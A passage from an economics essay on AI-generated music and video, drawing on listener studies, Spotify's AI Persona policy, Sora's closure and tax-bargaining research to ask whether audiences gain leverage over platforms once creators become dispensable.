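The best-known figure comes from the first Deezer survey, in October 2025. Ipsos played three clips to 9,000 adults and asked them whether each was fully AI-generated, and 97% failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three clips were rock, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

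This was a very small test. If passing meant judging all three clips correctly, someone tossing a coin for each would pass 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of participants passed. Either these clips were misleading or many people declined to guess. The test can't show how often people generally recognise AI music.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful experiment. Participants heard pairs of songs, one AI and one human, and could label one, both or neither as AI, or say they couldn't tell. The AI songs were ones Suno users had posted on Reddit, which avoids the risk of researchers choosing unusually good or bad ones. The analysis covered 308 people and 1,232 answers.

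When the researchers paired songs at random, people who picked one of the two as the AI song were right 53% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The rate rose to 66% when the two songs closely resembled each other, and to 75% when they also had lyrics. A close match seems to make the remaining differences, often in the voice, easier to notice. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

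The random pairs are closer to ordinary listening, since a streaming service doesn't play a song next to its nearest human equivalent. The songs date from February 2025 or earlier, and Suno has since replaced its models, so listeners might do worse today.

People often like AI music when they don't know AI made it. Figueiredo and colleagues cite a benchmark by Grötschla and colleagues in which participants generally preferred AI songs to closely related ones by independent artists.

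Labels can change which music listeners prefer. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports an experiment on music for calm and upbeat moods, in which some participants saw correct labels and others saw AI music labelled as human. The share who preferred the AI piece for calm was 41% with correct labels and 72% with false ones. For an upbeat mood, it was 37% and 50%. The odds of preferring the AI piece were three times as high when people believed it was human, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.4, so the effect could be modest or very large.

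Participants who saw no labels preferred the AI piece more often for calm music (69%) than for upbeat music (39%), but across all the groups, the difference between calm and upbeat music wasn't statistically significant. The preference among those participants would fit the success of Endel, whose listeners want sound to sleep or work to and may not care who made it.

The experiment suggests that A in the bargaining model is lower when listeners know what they are hearing. It can't show how much lower, because A depends on whether people would skip songs, listen less or cancel a subscription, and participants only chose between two clips with nothing at stake.

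### What people say and what they play

Many survey respondents dislike AI-generated music. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 80% wanted labels on both AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. Sixty percent wanted to keep such songs out of the main charts, up from 52% a year earlier. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the entertainment data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, as some people went from positive to negative views. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

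Fewer people say they would avoid the music. In 2025, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening, and 45% wanted a way to filter such songs out. The share wanting a filter fell to 41% in 2026, so the wish to avoid AI music seems to have weakened slightly even as disapproval grew stronger. Among the same users, 61% said they would listen at least once out of curiosity.

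Deezer examined the playlists of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one fully AI-generated track in nearly 57% of them. In the survey, however, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

One track is a low threshold, and people who change services may not be typical listeners. Detection errors could also inflate the number a little. Deezer says it wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At that rate, up to 10% of people with 1,000-song libraries would have a track wrongly flagged. Wu and colleagues, however, conclude that current detection methods lack accuracy or robustness. Even so, many listeners evidently saved AI songs without knowing it, so their behaviour doesn't contradict their stated dislike of AI music.

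Deezer plans to introduce a switch before the end of 2026 that will remove fully AI-generated music from search results. The share of users who turn it on will be a better test of listeners' preferences than the surveys. If about 41% do, the surveys measured a real preference. If only a few do, most of the dislike was probably too weak to cost a platform much, though some people will never find the switch.

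### Spotify's rules of 2026

Spotify long resisted treating AI music differently from other music. In August 2025 a spokesperson told NPR that the company "doesn't police the tools artists use" (Michigan Public, 2025). The A.V. Club's *Spotify promises it's dealing with the AI slop* quotes a statement from Spotify that it treats all music equally, whatever tools were used to make it. An executive also denied that Spotify promoted AI music for financial benefit.

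In April 2026 Spotify began awarding verification badges, and by August it had verified hundreds of thousands of profiles, most of them independent artists. On 11 August it announced a second badge, "AI Persona", for profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. Artists can declare this themselves. Spotify also reviews profiles, starting with those above a certain audience size, and artists can appeal its decisions. The AI Persona badges began to appear in mid-September.

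More importantly, Spotify now leaves AI Personas out of its editorial playlists and algorithmic suggestions by default. Listeners have to search for such an act or follow it to hear its music. The company said listeners had made clear that they disliked finding out that a seemingly human artist was AI-generated.

404 Media's *Spotify's AI problem is so bad random people are stepping in* provides independent evidence of such complaints. It describes listeners who built their own trackers of AI music on Spotify. One tracker, SoullessMusic, also collects posts from people who felt tricked.

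The rule covers who the artist appears to be, and Spotify says it isn't about how the music was made. A real person could therefore upload songs generated entirely by Suno under his own name and photograph and avoid the badge. A songwriter who plays every note but uses a realistic AI-generated face as his own might receive it. Spotify's separate AI Credits feature lets artists disclose AI's part in making a song, but using it is optional. *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026) reports that human artists who use AI as a tool can stay verified, and that Spotify still pays ordinary royalties on genuine streams of AI music.

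On 20 October Spotify said it had excluded more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations during 2026 and given thousands of profiles the AI Persona badge. It also said it had deleted more than 75 million spam tracks. Houghton dates those deletions to the previous year, but EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that Spotify gave no period for them. It adds that the 50 million excluded tracks may still be on the service.

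Neither number is a count of AI songs. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) quotes a statement that lists duplicates and artificially short tracks among Spotify's targets, and people made both long before generative AI. Spotify finds them by combining several signals, including listeners' behaviour, upload patterns and outside detection tools, because it considers AI detection too limited to use alone.

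### Why Spotify changed course

Listeners objected to AI acts that passed as human. A clear label would deal with that complaint, so the complaint explains Spotify's badge better than its exclusion of AI acts from recommendations, which also applies to acts that openly say they are AI. Spotify may think that listeners dislike AI acts even when they know about them, as the labelling experiment suggests some would, and it may also have had other reasons.

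Fraud is one reason to remove or hide AI music. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that a platform pays royalties from a limited pool, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else. Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* notes that large payouts attract bad actors, and that its annual payouts grew from $1 billion in 2014 to $10 billion in 2024. This is a good reason to delete spam but a poor reason to hide an AI act that has real fans. Streaming fraud also isn't mainly an AI problem, at least on Deezer. Even if AI tracks drew 3% of streams there and 85% of those were fake, they would account for only about a third of the fraud.

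Fake streams also take more money from other artists and labels, who have to share a smaller pool, than from the platform itself. A platform may therefore act on fraud because its suppliers demand it, which makes it hard to separate fraud from record company pressure as a reason for acting.

That pressure exists. *Dream machine* (2026) lists, among many items on the subject, a January 2026 headline about Universal Music's chief attacking the growth of AI slop on streaming services. By October, Universal and Sony were suing DistroKid, a company that delivers independent musicians' songs to streaming services, over AI music. Spotify has written that "listeners and rightsholders" need to be able to trust who made the music. The labels could threaten to withdraw recordings that no AI can replace. Still, none of this connects a label to the persona rule in particular, and musicians such as SZA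 and Lorde were publicly criticising AI at the same time.

Fraud probably accounts for most of the deleted tracks. Listeners' tastes and labels' interests both seem plausible reasons for the persona rule. If Spotify was mainly responding to listeners who want living musicians, new musicians have some protection while that taste lasts. If it was mainly protecting its relationship with the labels, the owners of old recordings have the leverage, and a label that earns enough from licensing AI could stop objecting.

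The rule also cost Spotify little. Spotify pays the same royalties on an AI act's streams as on a human's, so it saves nothing when listeners move from one to the other. In the bargaining model, a high A comes from no longer having to pay creators, and Spotify can't get that saving from other people's AI songs at ordinary royalty rates. Adopting the rule would be a harder choice if Spotify generated the music itself and could keep the royalty.

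## What audiences supply once creators are dispensable

Even if Spotify made its own songs and kept the royalties, it would still need people to listen. An audience supplies a platform with subscription payments, attention that advertisers buy, and behavioural data on what people play, skip and search for. Most people supply at least two of these at once. The distinction matters because a platform loses different amounts of each when someone leaves.

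### Subscriptions and advertising

Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Q3 2026*, reported that subscribers paid €4.487 billion of Spotify's €4.969 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 90%. The other €482 million came from advertising. Spotify had 306 million subscribers and 499 million users of its free, ad-supported tier, so it earned an average of a little under €15 from each subscriber over the three months and a little under €1 from each free user.

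The gap is wider after costs. Spotify's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as royalties, was 34.5% on subscriptions and 18.7% on advertising (杨, 2026, *Spotify 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 5.18 亿欧元*, DoNews). On those figures, Spotify loses about as much gross profit when one subscriber leaves as when 28 free users do. This comparison somewhat undervalues free users, because some of them subscribe later. In Sweden, Spotify's oldest market, half of users pay (Cobb, 2026, *Spotify Hits 306 Million Premium Subscribers as Revenue Grows 16%*).

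Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns almost all its revenue by selling advertisers its users' attention. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the same quarter. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, or nearly 98%, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

Advertising complicates the comparison between an audience and a tax base, because the money comes from advertisers rather than viewers. In Beblawi's terms, advertisers look like foreigners paying from outside, but they pay only if people are watching, so an advertising-funded platform still needs its audience. The closest case in his essay is tourism, which doesn't make a country a rentier state if most of its people help to earn the money.

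Meta has come to depend more on each person. Advertising brought in about $17.30 per daily user in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $14.10 a year earlier, while the number of daily users rose only 3%, to 3.64 billion. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta showed 10% more ads, so the average price of an ad must have risen by about 14%. These are averages, and losing someone with little money to spend would cost Meta much less than losing someone advertisers compete to reach.

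### Behavioural data

Behavioural data mostly earns money indirectly, by helping a platform choose what to show people so that they keep paying or watching. Once AI makes the works, the same data can also guide what the platform makes. A songwriter can rely on her own ear, but a company training a music model needs to learn which results people enjoy. Suno tracks which version of a song each user prefers for this reason.

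Sacra's *Why Sora failed* argues that data of this kind gave established video platforms an advantage over OpenAI, whose Sora model generated short videos. The owners of TikTok, YouTube and Kwai could train their models on a huge daily supply of new videos and on records of how viewers responded, while OpenAI had to make deals with Shutterstock and Disney for material. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that by the spring of 2026 the best version of Sora ranked 19th on one leaderboard of video models, well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google. The ranking fits Sacra's explanation, but those companies may simply have put more money and effort into video.

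One person's data is worth much less to a platform than one person's subscription. Suppose a service uses data from a million listeners to estimate how many people like a song. If 1% of the listeners leave at random, the estimate's typical error grows by only about 0.5%, while the service loses 1% of its subscription income. The service also keeps the data those listeners already supplied, although it becomes less useful as tastes change.

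A small group can matter more if nobody else shares its taste. If everyone who listens to Portuguese fado left the service, it would soon have little evidence of which new fado songs were good, unless software that imitates listeners could provide it.

Platforms sometimes want more information than clicks provide. Spotify has begun testing a Taste Profile, which shows subscribers in the United States how the company understands their taste and lets them edit it. A listener who corrects the profile tells Spotify something it might never have worked out from her plays, such as that she put on the nursery rhymes for her daughter. She has little reason to make that effort on a service she dislikes.

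### What a departing subscriber costs

Replacing creators can make each subscriber matter more. Suppose a listener pays a streaming service 10 a year, and creators take 7 of it. If she cancels, the service loses 10 in revenue but no longer owes creators 7, so it is 3 worse off. If AI supplies the music instead, at a cost of 0.5 per listener, the service is 9.5 worse off when she cancels.

This changes which improvements are worth making. Suppose a better search tool would cost 50,000 and keep 10,000 subscribers who would otherwise cancel for the year. With human creators, those subscribers are worth 30,000 to the service, so it doesn't build the tool. With AI supply, they are worth 95,000, so it does. To break even, the tool would have to keep about 16,700 subscribers with human creators, but only about 5,300 with AI supply.

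In the creators' bargaining model, the platform keeps the money that musicians lose. On an AI-supplied platform, that money depends on listeners staying, so the change that reduces creators' leverage also increases the audience's.

Spotify keeps about 3.45 of every 10 that subscribers pay, which is close to the starting figure of 3. But AI supply wouldn't remove all of Spotify's direct costs, because they include more than payments to creators. The rise from 3 to 9.5 is therefore nearer to an upper limit than a forecast.

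The example also assumes that creators' pay falls when a subscriber leaves. That is roughly how music streaming works, because royalties come out of a pool that shrinks with revenue. But a video service that has already paid a studio a fixed fee for a series saves nothing on the series when someone cancels, so it loses the full 10. Replacing the studio with AI would not make that subscriber any more valuable. Similarly, Meta doesn't pay most people who post on Instagram, so it already keeps nearly all the advertising money their posts attract. AI-made posts could help Meta by holding people's attention longer, but they wouldn't save it much in payments to creators.

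### How the result changes

Three further assumptions matter greatly: the price stays at 10, demand doesn't fall, and the service has no easier way to keep people. The table shows what happens to the search tool when each assumption fails, and when AI supply is expensive.

| | Cost of losing one subscriber | Value of the search tool | Does the service build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human creators take 7 | 3 | 30,000 | No |
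| AI supply costs 0.5 | 9.5 | 95,000 | Yes |
| AI supply, and the price falls to 5 | 4.5 | 45,000 | No |
| AI supply, and 60% of subscribers leave | 9.5 | 38,000 | No |
| AI supply, and a cheaper method keeps the same people | 9.5 | Nothing extra | No |
| AI supply costs 12 | −2 | −20,000 | No |

The price could fall because rivals can buy AI music too. At a price of 5, losing a subscriber still costs the company more than it did with human creators, but not enough to justify the search tool, which requires a price above 5.5. Below 3.5, losing a subscriber costs the company less than it did with human creators. Listeners may not mind, since they get the service for a third of what they used to pay, but competition has lowered the price without giving them more leverage over the company.

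A company may have good reason to drop its creators even if most of its listeners object, and may then neglect improvements that it would have made for a larger audience. Suppose the service starts with a million subscribers and the search tool always keeps one in every hundred. If 60% of subscribers leave because they dislike AI music, the tool keeps only 4,000 people, who are worth 38,000, so the service doesn't build it. Yet the service is better off than it was with human creators, because 400,000 subscribers at 9.5 each bring in 3.8 million, compared with 3 million from the original million at 3 each. It could lose more than two-thirds of its audience and still be better off.

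The last assumption is the most worrying. Suppose the service could keep the same 10,000 people by making it hard to cancel, at a cost of 40,000 for the redesign and the complaints. With human creators, this would produce a net loss of 10,000, so the service would leave the cancel button alone. With AI supply, it would produce a net gain of 55,000, more than the 45,000 from the search tool. Replacing creators would then have made it profitable to trap people. The higher margin gives a company a stronger reason to keep its subscribers, but no particular reason to do so by improving the service.

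If generating content with AI costs a company more than its audience pays, the company does better when the audience leaves. This fits OpenAI's experience with video fairly well, though it may seem unlikely for music, which is cheap to generate.

### The Sora app

OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the Sora app on 30 September 2025. The app generated short videos from users' typed descriptions, and other users could watch them in a feed much like TikTok's. Users could also put themselves into the videos after recording their faces. OpenAI hoped to capture the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

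TBPN Digest's *Sam Altman and Bill Peebles on Sora's launch* (2025) reported that the Sora app had 2 million weekly users within ten days. The app reached the top of the US App Store, and its daily users peaked at around a million before falling below 500,000. Sacra put monthly downloads at about 3.3 million in November and 1 million in February. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the app shut down on 26 April.

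A Wall Street Journal report quoted by Kotaku said Sora was losing about $1 million a day, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter. PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI’s Juvenile Culture* (2026), an opinion piece, put the running cost at $15 million a day and Sora's total revenue at $1.4 million. The two accounts can't describe the same days, because losing $1 million on costs of $15 million would require $14 million in daily revenue. The revenue figure probably leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, which included access to Sora and were Sora's main source of income.

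Even the lower loss came to $2 a day for each of Sora's half a million daily users. Meta earns about 19 cents a day in advertising from each of its daily users. If OpenAI had earned as much per user from advertising on Sora, the income would have covered less than a tenth of the loss.

Part of the trouble was that Sora's users generated so many videos. A larger audience spreads the cost of a hit song, but each new Sora user could generate more videos, each of which used a good deal of computing power. According to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that people were generating much more than the company had expected and that many videos were for "very small audiences". AI supply is cheap for a platform when many people enjoy the same work, but it may not be when everyone asks for their own.

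Sora also had many human creators. About 70% of its early users made videos. They didn't need cameras, actors or sets, but they still had to think of something worth making. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) explained that the feed favoured "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling".

Sora also borrowed from professional creators. Kotaku described users copying characters from shows such as *Dragon Ball Z* and *SpongeBob*. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures after families' estates and an actors' union objected, and it made a deal with Disney to bring the studio's characters to the app. When people stopped using Sora, it lost people who made videos as well as people who watched them, so we can't infer from the decline how long an audience would watch videos that a company generated without users' help.

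### Why OpenAI closed it

OpenAI's video app Sora may have failed because it couldn't keep an audience. Its daily users fell by at least half, and downloads were dropping well before it closed. In December, when most apps do well, new downloads were 32% lower than in November, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). If so, its failure supports the idea that a platform supplied by AI still needs an audience.

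Sacra notes that people did watch AI videos, but mostly on Instagram and TikTok, where the videos also went viral. Those apps already had billions of users and a lot of human-made video. People who enjoy an occasional AI clip between videos from their friends may not want a feed of nothing else, or may just not want to open another app.

The other explanation is that OpenAI had better uses for its computers. The company told Engadget that its demand for computing power was growing. Before announcing the closure, it had reportedly moved Sora's share of that power to a new model for coding and business products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal report, gives competition from Anthropic as the main reason. It also mentions copyright disputes and fears inside OpenAI that low-quality videos were harming its brand.

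The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI would probably have found the computing power if Sora's users had paid enough, and a larger audience on the free tier would have made the losses worse. I therefore think the closure is better evidence about whether Sora's users paid enough to cover their costs than about whether people like AI videos. Rivals such as xAI and Google carried on with video models, so the demand for computing power didn't force every company out.

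Sora's users had very little leverage. If they had all left, OpenAI would have lost some subscriptions but saved about $1 million a day, and it could have used the computers for customers who paid more. A company that only streams music can't abandon its listeners so easily, because it has no other business.

Altman has since offered another reason. In an interview quoted by Wideframe's *What Altman Said on the Mostly Human Podcast*, he said that keeping viewers would have required "decisions to win that we just didn't want to make". The article interprets this as features designed to maximise viewing time. Altman had experienced their effect on TikTok, which he made himself learn while OpenAI was building Sora and deleted after spending three hours on it one Saturday, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026).

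This is a flattering explanation for closing an unpopular and expensive app, and it came after the closure. If it is true, OpenAI faced the same choice as the service with the hidden cancel button but rejected the method. It could afford to because most of its income came from elsewhere.

Sora may return in a form that needs no feed and whose paying customers are creators. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was planning a revival. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, OpenAI was negotiating with a new company founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former Dropbox executive. The plan was to sell the technology to film-makers as a professional tool, but the two sides had not agreed terms.

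### Meta's Vibes

Meta released Vibes, a competing app for AI-generated video, less than a week before Sora 2. Vibes could be a better test than Sora because Meta already had billions of users and a very profitable way of selling their attention. Like OpenAI, Meta had many other uses for its computers, but it could more easily afford to run an unprofitable feed while it found out whether people would watch.

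The evidence about how many do is poor. Futurism called Vibes a "long-forgotten footnote in AI slop history", but that was a joke in an article about Sora's early success, not a measurement. Meta's figure of 3.64 billion daily users doesn't help either, because it counts anyone who uses Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or another of the company's main apps, whether or not they use Vibes.

A large number of Vibes users wouldn't settle the matter by itself. If people spent half an hour on Vibes and half an hour less on Instagram, Meta would have no more attention to sell. Like Sora's early figures, the number could also include many people who came to make videos rather than watch them. Better evidence would be how long people who never make a video spend on Vibes, and whether they keep coming back after the novelty wears off.

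## When paying gives audiences influence

Audiences don't automatically gain a say in what a platform does, even when their leaving can cost it a lot of money. Governments have long depended on taxpayers in a similar way, and some offered them a parliament in return for their money, while others sent armed collectors. Political scientists have tried to explain the difference, and their explanations give a rough test of whether subscribers and viewers are likely to have influence.

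### How taxpayers gained a say

England is the usual example. Moore (2007), in *How Does Taxation Affect the Quality of Governance?*, cites figures showing that Parliament authorised about a quarter of the Crown's revenue between 1560 and 1640, and 97% between 1689 and 1714.

Moore explains such changes as a bargain. A ruler without the outside rent that Beblawi described has to collect money from people who would rather keep it. Taxation draws those people into politics, where they organise to resist the tax or to watch how the ruler spends it. Force is expensive, so the ruler may do better by giving them some control over taxes and spending in exchange for willing payment. Both sides can gain, because taxpayers who know what they will owe can invest more safely and the ruler can plan further ahead. A legislature gives them somewhere to make these deals.

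Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argue that taxpayers get better terms in this bargain when they can more easily move what the government wants to tax. Suppose a king needs money from a landowner and a wool merchant. The landowner can't take the fields abroad, so the king can tax them without asking what the landowner wants. The merchant can send the wool money to Antwerp, so the king has a reason to ask the merchant which wars and trade rules would make it worthwhile to keep the money at home. Bates and Lien's model therefore explains how some groups gain control over policy and why others don't.

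People who can't leave may still have some influence. Levi (1988), in *Of Rule and Revenue*, called most tax payment "quasi-voluntary". People choose to pay, but they know the state may punish them if it catches them refusing. No state can afford to chase everyone, so it relies on most people paying without being chased. In Levi's account, they do this as long as they believe the government will keep its promises and other people are paying too. A government that breaks its promises can therefore lose revenue even if nobody emigrates.

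These accounts suggest that paying brings influence under four conditions. People must be able to withhold the money, notice that they are paying it, and be able to act together. The collector must also have no easy way to take the money without their consent.

Uganda's graduated tax failed the last condition. Every adult man owed it, and the government could jail those who didn't pay. Martin (2016), in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, describes the state as enforcing it through coercion, without bargaining. Ugandans got rid of it only after the opposition made it a rallying point. They had little chance of refusing to pay, so their influence came from politics.

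Market traders in the Ugandan town of Lira were in a stronger position. They paid the city a fee to sell their goods. In 2012 the city stopped collecting the market's rubbish, and customers began to stay away. The traders dumped buckets of rubbish in front of City Hall and threatened to do the same at councillors' houses. Collection quickly resumed. The traders all knew about the fee, worked side by side and had the same complaint. They didn't have to stop paying, because they could make it unpleasant for officials to ignore them.

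Governments can also weaken taxpayers by dividing them. Moore once argued strongly that more taxation would improve government, but in *Tax and the Governance Dividend* (Moore, 2015) he expected smaller and less reliable benefits. He had come to think governments have considerable control over the bargaining. They can give large taxpayers private concessions, which leaves the rest without their most powerful allies. In some markets in northern Ghana, collectors let larger traders off the daily fee, so these traders could pay less in a month than small ones. In Vietnam, small firms complained that big companies pursued their own tax exemptions and took little part in business associations, which left the associations weak.

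Many subscription services do something similar by offering three months at half price to customers who start to cancel. The discount keeps the people most ready to leave, and the company doesn't have to change whatever annoyed them.

### Experiments on paying and demanding

Comparisons between countries have not settled whether taxes make people more demanding, so several researchers have run experiments. These mostly measure what citizens ask for or are willing to do, not whether the government gives way.

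The largest change in real taxation came in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government began its first citywide property tax campaign, and Weigel (2020) studied the results in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*. The government randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods to include. In the chosen neighbourhoods, collectors went door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house and asked for the money on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves, and hardly any did.

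The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also made people about 5 percentage points (31%) more likely to attend a town hall meeting or put an evaluation of the government in a box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time, so the increase reflects more than politeness in answering a survey. Weigel measured the effect an average of eight months after the campaign and found no sign of fading.

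Participation was linked to being registered as a taxpayer, but people who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than people who hadn't. One resident complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, and asked why anyone there should pay. Weigel concludes that bargaining explains the results best. But some people who took part had already paid, so they could no longer threaten to withhold payment. The campaign may also have persuaded people that the government was more capable than they had thought, and so worth talking to.

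On a streaming service, a free user whom the company keeps asking to subscribe is most like a registered householder who hasn't paid. That user can still set conditions for paying. A long-standing subscriber may be in a weaker position than Kananga's residents, because the Congolese campaign was new, while a subscription can renew every month for years. ICTD, a research centre that studies taxation in poorer countries, asks whether the effect wears off as people get used to requests for tax.

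Martin's laboratory games in Kampala tested whether people become more demanding even when they have no chance to bargain. The experiment had 371 participants, 296 of whom played citizens. Each citizen faced a leader who divided a fund of 1,000 Ugandan shillings between the two of them. In one version, the citizen received a wage of 1,000 shillings and lost half of it to a tax, which the experimenters doubled to make the fund. In the other, the citizen received 500 shillings and the fund came from outside, like oil money or aid. In both versions, the citizen had 500 shillings and the leader had 1,000 by the time the leader had to decide.

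Citizens could then spend 100 shillings to have 400 taken from the leader. Nobody received the 400, and the two players would not knowingly meet again, so a citizen who cared only about money would never do it. But most did if the leader kept too much. Citizens in the untaxed version demanded an average of 408 shillings to not punish the leader, and taxed citizens demanded about 460, or 13% more. The difference was about 30% among the groups with the most experience of paying taxes.

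Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. Taxed citizens had held the money, if only briefly, and wanted it back. Loss aversion may apply less to a subscription, because people choose to buy it and get something in return. A sudden price rise, or the removal of something they thought they had paid for, seems more likely to feel like a loss.

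Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, found more mixed results in an experiment with 1,863 people in 93 villages in Blora, a district of Central Java in Indonesia. Some paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard how much of its budget came from taxes. Others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls such as natural resource revenue. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and more likely to turn against the politician in office, but there was little evidence that they were more willing to take part in politics. Loomas and colleagues later used Paler's data and code to reproduce seven of the study's eight claims, at least approximately.

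The main evidence against the theory comes from Ghana and Uganda. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2017), in *Taxation without representation*, gave people a chance to sign petitions and donate money towards scrutiny of government spending. About half did so, but people were no more likely to act over tax revenue than over oil revenue or aid. The same was true of richer people, better-educated people and those who paid taxes. The samples were large and representative, so this result deserves more weight than one from a single laboratory game.

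The published version, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), suggests two reasons. First, people often pay value-added tax without noticing it because shops include it in their prices. In separate experiments in Uganda, people were less willing to punish leaders over taxes they noticed less. Second, people may feel that all public money belongs to them, whatever its source. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found support for this idea in further experiments in Uganda and Ghana, where a stronger sense of owning public money made people demand more from the government.

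The results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies that found an effect made paying more noticeable. In Kananga a collector came to the door, and in Kampala an experimenter took half the citizen's wage. The studies that found no effect compared how people responded to different kinds of government revenue, which reminds them less strongly that they have paid. So there is fairly good evidence that people become more demanding when someone visibly asks them for money, but much less evidence that they do so merely because their money is in the budget.

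### Subscriptions and attention

Subscriptions and attention do quite differently on the four conditions.

| | Subscription | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Can people withhold it? | Yes, by cancelling, though they lose the service | Yes, by closing the app, but they have to break a habit |
| Do they notice paying? | Usually, because the charge appears on a bank statement | Hardly, because the advertiser gets the bill |
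| Can they act together? | With difficulty, unless a public event prompts many to cancel at once | With more difficulty, because cutting back leaves no clear moment of protest |
| Can the company cheaply take it without consent? | Not openly, but automatic renewal lets it keep charging people who have forgotten | To some extent, through notifications and videos that start by themselves |

Subscribers can withhold payment more easily than most taxpayers because cancelling a subscription carries no legal penalty. In this they resemble Bates and Lien's merchant, who could move his money out of the country. But the merchant had influence partly because he stayed long enough to tell the king what he wanted. Someone who cancels a subscription may give no reason, or may tick "too expensive" just because it is the first option listed. The company then knows it has lost a customer but not which decision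 to reverse.

Another problem is that few people who supply attention think of an evening on Instagram as a payment they could withhold, even though they can put down the phone. Advertisers know they are paying and can say exactly what they want in return. When an audience and an advertiser want different things, the advertiser is more likely to raise it with the company.

Advertisers aren't always powerful either. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies paused their advertising on Facebook over its handling of hate speech. Facebook's revenue that quarter was still higher than a year earlier, because millions of smaller advertisers kept buying ads. One advertiser among millions, much like one subscriber, has little influence alone.

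### Why the smaller group often wins

The economist Mancur Olson explained this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who didn't take part, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is strongest in a large group, where each person's share of the benefit is small and their absence makes little difference.

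Suppose a music service would lose $10 million if either its 1,000 musicians or its 10 million listeners left, so the two groups have equal leverage. They want opposite things from a new rule, and each group has $10 million at stake, which is $10,000 per musician but only $1 per listener. If campaigning takes $20 worth of a person's time, it is worthwhile for a musician if it raises the chance of success by just 0.2 percentage points, but not for a listener even if it guarantees success.

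The musicians can also hire help more easily. If each gives $100, they have $100,000 for a lawyer or an organiser. The listeners could raise the same sum with a cent each, but collecting 10 million separate cents would cost far more than it brought in.

If AI makes creators dispensable, leverage moves from creators, who are relatively good at organising, to audiences, who are bad at it. Musicians would still have unions and lawyers, but they would have less to threaten the service with. Each listener might be worth more to the company, as in the earlier example of the AI-supplied service, but listeners might still have no one to represent them.

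The collective-action problem matters less when a person can get what they want by leaving. If an app is slow, each listener gains by switching to a faster one, and the company loses customers without anyone organising a campaign. The problem is more serious when leaving doesn't give people what they want. A listener who worries that a service is making popular music duller can cancel, but one cancellation won't change the music.

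It can also be hard to tell which group's pressure a company has responded to, as with Spotify's AI Persona rule.

Olson's argument explains why large groups often fail to act, but it predicts too little protest. People join boycotts that require some sacrifice and bring them no direct benefit. The citizens in Martin's study gave up money to punish a stranger, and taxed citizens did so more readily. Millions of subscribers might therefore act together if something angers them at the same time.

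### Disney and Jimmy Kimmel

That happened to Disney in September 2025. On 17 September its television network, ABC, suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show after he commented on the political reaction to the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Many viewers responded by cancelling Disney+ and Hulu, the company's streaming services. On 22 September Disney announced that Kimmel would return the next night.

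Antenna, which estimates streaming subscriptions, reported that 8% of Disney+'s US subscribers cancelled in September, up from 4% in August. Hulu's cancellation rate rose from 5% to 10%. Netflix's stayed at about 2%, so the rise wasn't common to all streaming services. Antenna estimated about 3 million cancellations for Disney+ and 4.1 million for Hulu.

If about half of those cancellations would have happened anyway, the extra ones came to roughly 3.5 million. At $10 a month each, they would have cost Disney about $105 million in revenue over a quarter, equal to about 30% of the $352 million operating profit its streaming business made in the quarter that ended on 27 September. Most of that would have come out of profit, because Disney had already paid for most of its programmes and would have saved little when people left.

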